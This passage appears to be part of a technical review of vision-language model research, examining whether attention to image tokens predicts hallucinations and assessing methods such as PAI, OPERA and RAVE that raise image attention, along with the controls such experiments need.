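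Chen and colleagues divided each token's attention by the total on the image, so the correlation concerns which region the model attends to, not how much of its attention goes to the image. Their tests of the whole image measure reliance more directly. Across 2,064 dialogues with Qwen, removing the image after the first turn made the later answers harder to predict on average, but in a quarter of the dialogues it made them easier to predict. The model relied on the image most for questions about counts and colors.

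Discarding image tokens did more damage as the dialogue went on. When the researchers kept only the one-eighth of image tokens that received the most attention in the first turn, the average loss per answer token rose by 0.008 in the first turn and by 0.289 in the tenth. They also let the model write its own answers in the 516 dialogues that depended most on the image. When they kept a quarter of the image tokens, chosen the same way, the share of answers from the second turn on that exactly matched the reference answers fell from 53.1 to 46.0 percent. In a smaller sample examined by hand, the model's most common error was to deny the presence of something that was in the picture.

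Chen and colleagues also compared facts that the model had already stated with facts it hadn't. The keys and values of its earlier replies could replace those of the image for stated facts, but not reliably for unstated ones. This supports the interpretation that written text can replace the image only for the facts it states. For example, a model that has just said where the red triangle is may need the image again to count the blue objects beside it.

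## Whether image attention predicts errors, and what raising it does

A vision-language model hallucinates when it describes something the image doesn't show, such as a dog in a picture without one. A common explanation is that the model attended too little to the image and relied on its language prior instead. Visual forgetting applies this explanation to long answers. If the explanation is right, the model should attend less to the image when it answers wrongly than when it answers similar questions correctly, and raising image attention should prevent errors.

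### High image attention behind a wrong answer

In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) showed LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a cricket player and asked, "Is the cricket bat under the batter's body?" It wasn't, but the model answered "Yes" with a probability of 0.58. They measured each layer's image share at the last position, averaged over heads. They also applied the model's final output step to each layer's vector to see whether that layer favored "Yes" or "No".

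"Yes" overtook "No" in the intermediate layers and was well ahead before the final layer. The image share stayed high throughout and peaked at the layer that produced the wrong answer, so low image attention can't explain every hallucination. But this example only compares layers within a single run. The image share might have been even higher on a similar question that the model got right.

Cao and colleagues propose measuring how unevenly attention is spread over the image instead. They arrange each head's weights on the image tokens in a grid, $A^{(\ell,h)}$, and apply a Laplacian filter $K$, which compares each patch with its neighbors. The energy of layer $\ell$ is the size of the result, averaged over the $H$ heads:

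$$E^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\bigl\|K * A^{(\ell,h)}\bigr\|$$

Energy is low when attention changes smoothly across the picture and high when it changes sharply between patches. In the cricket example, it peaked in an intermediate layer where "Yes" had begun to rise. It was lowest in a deeper layer, the only one where "No" briefly regained the lead. But energy also depends on the image share. Doubling every weight on the image doubles the energy, so a low-energy layer may simply have little image attention.

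They repeated the comparison on MME benchmark questions about the existence, number, position and color of objects, using only questions on which the model hallucinated. The layer with the highest image share favored the correct answer in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent for the layer with the lowest energy.

These percentages are less informative than they look because MME's questions have yes-or-no answers. When the final answer is wrong, any layer that favors the opposite answer is right. The 43 percent therefore mostly measures how often the low-energy layer disagrees with the final one, and a layer that chose "Yes" or "No" at random would be right half the time. The 7.7 percent means that the layer with the most image attention rarely disagrees with the final answer. In the cricket example, disagreement was hardly possible because that layer produced the answer.

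Including correctly answered questions could change the conclusion. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its low-energy layer disagrees with the final answer 43 percent of the time, whether that answer is right or wrong. Following that layer would correct about 9 of the 20 wrong answers and spoil about 34 of the 80 right ones. The comparison can't show that low energy identifies correct answers unless the layer disagrees much less often when the final answer is right.

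Cao and colleagues also built a method, LaSCD, that subtracts a small part of an intermediate layer's prediction from the final one. They tested several ways to choose the layer, using CHAIR, which measures how often captions mention objects that aren't in the picture. Choosing the layer by image share lowered LLaVA-1.5's average CHAIR error from 32.7 to 30.4, but always using layer 20 lowered it further, to 29.0. Choosing by energy gave 29.7. The full method, which also adds a correction from the low-energy layer, reached 26.2.

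### Total attention in right and wrong answers

A better test compares the total attention to the image in wrong and right answers. Wang and colleagues did this for LLaVA-1.5 with questions about what people in photographs are doing. For example, the model might have to say whether someone is washing a cup when the picture shows them holding one. They measured what proportion of the last layer's attention to image and text went to the image.

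When the correct answer was "no", hallucinated answers tended to have more image attention than correct ones. On multiple-choice questions, there was no obvious difference. Neither result fits the explanation that too little image attention causes hallucination.

The result for questions whose correct answer is "no" may have more to do with the word "yes" than with hallucination. A wrong answer to such a question is always "yes", so wrong answers differ from right ones in wording as well as accuracy. If "yes" answers generally come with more image attention, the link would reverse on questions whose correct answer is "yes", where the right answers would have more image attention. Separating error from wording would require comparing right and wrong answers that use the same word.

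LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" far too often on this test. Its precision was 41 percent and its recall 97 percent, which together with its accuracy imply that it answered "yes" to about 71 percent of the questions whose answer was "no". Yet its probabilities still contained useful information about the actions. When Wang and colleagues used the probability of "yes" to rank pictures for each action, LLaVA-1.5 scored 68.4, compared with 60.5 for a version of CLIP fine-tuned on the same dataset. Many of its errors therefore seem to come from too low a threshold for "yes", which can happen without a shortage of attention to the image.

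The same experiment did find that hallucinated answers to the yes-or-no questions came with less attention to the key parts of the image and the text. Total attention and attention to the relevant area can therefore have opposite relationships to hallucination.

### Attention to the right part of the image

Even attention to the relevant area doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a dataset in which people had drawn boxes around the evidence for the answer in each image. They compared the attention on image tokens inside and outside these boxes, separately for right and wrong answers, in several model families.

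In the deeper layers, evidence tokens received more attention than the rest of the image whether or not the answer was correct. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention was spread almost evenly over the image in the first layer and concentrated on the evidence in roughly layers 16 to 26. The wrong answers included refusals despite the evidence being there, partly correct answers and invented details. In one case, the model attended to the right place but added "nano receiver" to the brand name "logitech", which Liu and colleagues attribute to the two often appearing together in the training text.

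They conclude that models often perceive the evidence and then fail to use it. The attention weights support only part of that. A model can attend strongly to a patch of small print even if the vision encoder failed to read it, in which case the model copied a vector that lacked the needed information. The result is also consistent with models attending less to the evidence when they answer wrongly. For example, the evidence could receive three times as much attention as the background in right answers and twice as much in wrong ones, which is still more than the background in both cases.

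Liu and colleagues used this result to design an intervention that changes the image instead of the attention weights. They take attention from the tenth of layers that best locate the evidence, smooth the resulting map, use it to highlight the image, and feed the highlighted image back into the model. They report that this consistently improves accuracy. If so, the attention map contained useful information about where the evidence was even when the model's first answer was wrong.

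### Whether the shape of attention predicts correctness

Some people treat a sharply focused attention map as a sign that an answer is reliable. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They averaged attention over heads and answer tokens, rescaled the weights on the image to sum to one, then calculated the map's entropy and counted the separate regions formed by its strongest parts.

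The main analysis pooled 3,090 examples: 1,000 questions about whether objects are present, 90 open-ended questions, and 2,000 about counting and spatial relations. These were the correlations with whether the answer was right:

| Property of the attention map | Correlation with correctness | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of separate regions | 0.001 | −0.034 to 0.036 |
| Entropy | −0.012 | −0.047 to 0.024 |

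The sample is large enough to rule out anything stronger than a weak linear relationship. But the rescaling removes the share of attention that goes to image tokens, so the correlations are evidence only about how attention is distributed among those tokens.

A linear correlation could also miss a more complicated pattern, such as errors being more common when attention is either very narrow or very diffuse. Mann and colleagues trained classifiers on attention to look for such patterns. With 11 summary features, the classifiers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with only 52 to 55 percent accuracy. A classifier that used attention from all 32 layers did better, with an AUROC of 0.725. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Attention evidently contains some information about correctness that a single measure of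 focus doesn't capture.

The vectors in the residual stream contained more information about errors. On questions about whether objects are present, a classifier trained on one layer's vectors reached an AUROC of 0.956 for LLaVA and 0.971 for Qwen2-VL, but only 0.738 for PaliGemma.

In one example, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention formed a single compact region, which would be a good sign under the focus theory, but it wrongly answered "No". The correct answer had grown stronger through the first ten layers, but the model suppressed it around layer 14.

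Despite the near-zero correlations, the patches that drew the most attention did affect the answers. When Mann and colleagues masked the top 30 percent, accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Masking tests whether the model uses those patches, while the correlations test whether a focused attention map goes with a correct answer. The results are compatible because a model can use a patch and still misread it. However, masking any 30 percent of an image may lower accuracy, so isolating the effect of the attention ranking requires a comparison with masking random patches.

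*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, June 2026) reports the same correlations, intervals and masking losses for the same three models. The two papers share a lead researcher and a pool of 3,090 examples, so they count as one body of evidence rather than a replication.

### Early methods for raising image attention

Researchers began building methods to raise image attention before most of these tests existed. *Paying More Attention to Image*, from 2024, introduced PAI, which requires no training. While the model writes its answer, PAI increases the attention score $s_j$ of every image token before the softmax:

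$$s_j' = s_j + \alpha\,|s_j|$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the increase. The absolute value ensures that negative scores rise too, so a score of −2 becomes −1 when $\alpha$ is 0.5. In a second step, PAI lowers the probability of words that the model would also predict from the text alone. The paper reported fewer invented objects in captions, but this improvement came from both steps together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of raising attention.

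PAI's first step also changes how attention is distributed within the image. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, image tokens with scores of 4 and 2 go to 6 and 3. The gap grows from 2 to 3, so the first token's attention weight rises from about 7 times the second's to about 20 times. The size of the increase also depends on the overall level of the scores, which doesn't affect the original attention weights. If an image token has a score of 0 and a text token a score of 1, PAI changes nothing. If both scores are 4 higher, the original weights are the same, but PAI raises the image token's score from 4 to 6, above the text token's 5.

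OPERA, also from 2024, uses beam search, in which a model keeps several possible continuations of its answer and compares them. It penalizes continuations in which recent words attend heavily to a single earlier text token, on the theory that the model is then relying on a summary of what it has written instead of on the picture. If the pattern persists, OPERA goes back and tries a different word. It doesn't edit attention weights, so it raises image attention only to the extent that the continuations it favors have more of it.

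OPERA's results with LLaVA-1.5 varied a lot between benchmarks. The first five rows come from Cao and colleagues and the last two from Wang and colleagues:

| Test | Without OPERA | With OPERA |
|---|---|---|
| Captions with an invented object (lower is better) | 50.0% | 47.8% |
| Mentioned objects that are invented (lower is better) | 15.4% | 14.6% |
| POPE, average accuracy | 79.8% | 84.2% |
| HallusionBench, accuracy | 41.5% | 41.2% |
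| MME, perception score | 1,509 | 1,474 |
| Yes-or-no questions about actions | 52.2% | 42.5% |
| Multiple-choice questions about actions | 57.4% | 57.3% |

The gain on POPE is the largest in the table, but it depends on the baseline. Cao and colleagues report an average POPE F1 score of 79.3 for unmodified LLaVA-1.5 and 83.6 with OPERA. Kang and colleagues report 85.9 for the unmodified model in their attention-sink experiments. The two baselines differ by 6.6 points, more than OPERA's 4.3-point gain, and the difference may come from how the two groups generated answers or which questions they used.

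The loss on questions about actions came from extra "yes" answers. The reported accuracy and F1 scores imply that, when the correct answer was "no", LLaVA said "yes" about 71 percent of the time without OPERA and 86 percent with it. OPERA was meant to make the model rely more on the image, but it increased LLaVA's existing bias toward "yes".

### Learning how much attention to add

PAI applies the same rule to every image token. Leng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAVE*, trained the model to choose the adjustment itself. Each layer learns to calculate one number $u_i$ from the query at position $i$ and another number $t_j$ from the key of image token $j$. It adds a function of their product to the attention score:

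$$s_{ij}' = s_{ij} + \tanh(u_i\,t_j)$$

The calculation uses the queries and keys before rotary encoding, to reduce the influence of position. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, the adjustment can multiply or divide an image token's exponentiated score by at most 2.72, so it can lower attention to a patch as well as raise it. A head with an image share of 0.20 could reach 0.40 at most. RAVE changes only a quarter of the heads, so if every head in a layer started at 0.20, the adjustment could directly raise the layer's average to about 0.25 at most.

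Leng and colleagues trained LLaVA-style models on the language model Mistral-7B with the same data and schedule but different kinds of attention. They also applied VAR, the method by Kang and colleagues that reallocates attention from sinks, to the finished standard model. These are average scores on nine benchmarks, six of which depend mainly on perception, such as reading documents and charts:

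| Method | Perception | Reasoning | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 32.2 | 25.1 | 29.8 |
| RAVE | 36.3 | 25.9 | 32.8 |
| D-ATTN (separate calculations for image and text) | 32.2 | 29.2 | 31.2 |
| GATED-ATTN (learned gate on the output of attention) | 30.5 | 23.9 | 28.3 |
| VAR | 31.9 | 24.8 | 29.6 |

RAVE gained most on tasks that require reading detail from the image. On DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, its score rose from 35.9 to 43.6. Leng and colleagues found that the RAVE model gave the image more attention than the standard model did at the first and last positions of the answer. The GATED-ATTN result is a useful control because it rules out the possibility that just any learned gate would have raised the scores.

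The gain still doesn't establish that more total attention caused it. RAVE can also move attention between patches, and the rest of the model was trained alongside it. A version that learned one fixed bonus per layer, the same for every image token, would raise the total without changing how each head distributes attention among patches. If that version gained much less than 3 points, most of RAVE's benefit would have to come from directing attention to better patches.

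RAVE also changes how the question tokens attend to the image before the answer begins. Applying it only while the model writes the answer gave an average of 31.9 instead of 32.8. So part of the benefit seems to depend on the text-mediated route, although a 0.9-point difference between two training runs isn't strong evidence. When Leng and colleagues added RAVE to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and continued its training, the gain over standard attention was smaller.

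### Checking the image again

Reasoning models often write sentences such as "Wait, let me check the figure again." In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models then take new information from the image. They made 800 pairs of nearly identical images with different correct answers to the same question. After a model had reasoned about one image, the researchers added a sentence about checking it again, swapped in the other image and let the model continue. To answer correctly, the model had to detect that its earlier reasoning no longer fit the image.

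Most models failed to detect the image swap, and models trained for long reasoning failed more often. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 88.8 percent in ordinary testing but 34.1 percent after the swap. The paper defines the ordinary score as the score on the second image, but the numbers match those it lists elsewhere for the first. Scores on the two images differ by at most 6.3 points for any model, far too little to explain the drop.

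The model did worse the more of the old reasoning it kept. Osaka and colleagues found something similar. After a model had written down the colors it needed, they swapped the stored image, and the model still followed its text. In normal use the image doesn't change partway through an answer, so it is often sensible for a model to rely on text it has already written. The failure is more serious here because the model has just written that it will look at the image again.

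A request from the user worked much better than the model's own sentence. When Shi and colleagues swapped the image and then added a new user message asking the model to re-examine it, the 235-billion-parameter thinking model scored 85.4 percent. They explain the difference by attention. For 100 cases, they measured the image share in four middle layers over the 100 tokens before and after the request or the self-reflective sentence. Averaging their figures over the four layers, and reading them as percentages, gives this comparison:

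| Qwen3-VL model | Image share after self-reflection | Accuracy | Image share after user request | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct | 4.1% | 46.6% | 5.9% | 58.2% |
| 8B Thinking | 4.2% | 36.6% | 5.2% | 67.5% |
| 235B Instruct | 1.9% | 61.3% | 2.7% | 77.9% |
| 235B Thinking | 1.6% | 34.1% | 2.0% | 85.4% |

Within each model, accuracy is higher in the condition with more image attention. But larger rises in attention don't always come with larger gains in accuracy. In the largest thinking model, accuracy rose 51 points as image attention rose from 1.6 to 2.0 percent, while in the smaller Instruct model a much larger rise in attention came with a gain of 12 points. Shi and colleagues describe the attention shift after self-reflection as negligible, yet in the 8-billion-parameter thinking model the image's share of attention nearly doubled, from 2.3 to 4.2 percent. The user's request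 produced a larger increase partly because attention was lower beforehand.

### What doubling image attention did

Shi and colleagues then doubled the attention weights on the image tokens, in every layer and head, while the 8-billion-parameter models continued after the swap. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 54.5 percent in the Instruct model and from 36.6 to 54.8 percent in the thinking model, which recovered almost half of what it had lost. Because this experiment changed attention directly instead of comparing it in right and wrong answers, it establishes that forcing attention toward the image can change a model's answer and often correct it.

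The result doesn't establish that insufficient visual attention drives the failure, although Shi and colleagues call it direct causal evidence of this. Suppose the old reasoning adds 5 to the log-odds of the old answer and the new image adds 3 to the log-odds of the new one, so the model gives the old answer. Doubling the image's contribution to 6 changes the answer, but so does halving the old reasoning's contribution to 2.5. The fact that doubling works therefore doesn't show whether the image had too little influence, the old reasoning had too much, or both had a normal amount and the old reasoning was simply wrong.

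The test also favors this intervention. After the swap, the image always supports the correct answer and the old reasoning usually supports a wrong one, so almost anything that shifts influence from text to image should raise accuracy. When the image stays the same, the reasoning is often right, and doubling image attention could lower accuracy. Running the same intervention without a swap would measure any such drop.

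The amount of attention to the image doesn't seem to fully explain the differences in accuracy. In the thinking model, the image share after self-reflection averaged 4.2 percent in the measured layers, so doubling it would give about 8 percent if nothing else changed. The user's request raised the share only to 5.2 percent, but accuracy reached 67.5 percent, compared with 54.8 percent from doubling. The request must have helped in some way other than increasing the image share, perhaps by changing which patches the model attended to or how it treated its earlier conclusion.

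### Controls for attention interventions

The most important control is to amplify attention to other tokens by the same amount. If the image receives 4 percent of attention, doubling its share adds 4 percentage points. A researcher could add those 4 points to the question tokens instead. If accuracy again rose by 18 points, the original gain would have come from the model attending less to its earlier reasoning, not from attending more to the image.

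Adding the same amount of attention to different tokens doesn't always have the same effect, since extra attention on a sink would barely change a head's output. A fairer comparison would add enough attention to change the head's output by the same distance as doubling the attention to the image does. As with attention knockout, researchers should also say whether the weights still sum to one afterwards. If they don't, the head's output may become unusually large, which could affect the answer by itself.

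To test whether the gain comes from the image's content, a researcher could double attention to the image tokens as before, but use an unrelated photograph or the original image from before the swap. If the gain depends on visual evidence, it should disappear with both. With the original image, the model should also become more likely to give its old answer.

None of these controls would show that low attention caused the original error. To test that, a researcher would need similar questions that the model answers correctly and incorrectly, and would first have to find that image attention is lower for the incorrect answers. The researcher would then raise attention for those questions, but only to the level measured for the correct answers. Doubling it may overshoot that level, and an answer that changes only after an overshoot is weak evidence that attention was originally too low. It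 would be just as useful to lower attention for the correctly answered questions to the level measured for the incorrect ones. If that produced the same errors, the case that too little attention causes hallucination would be much stronger.
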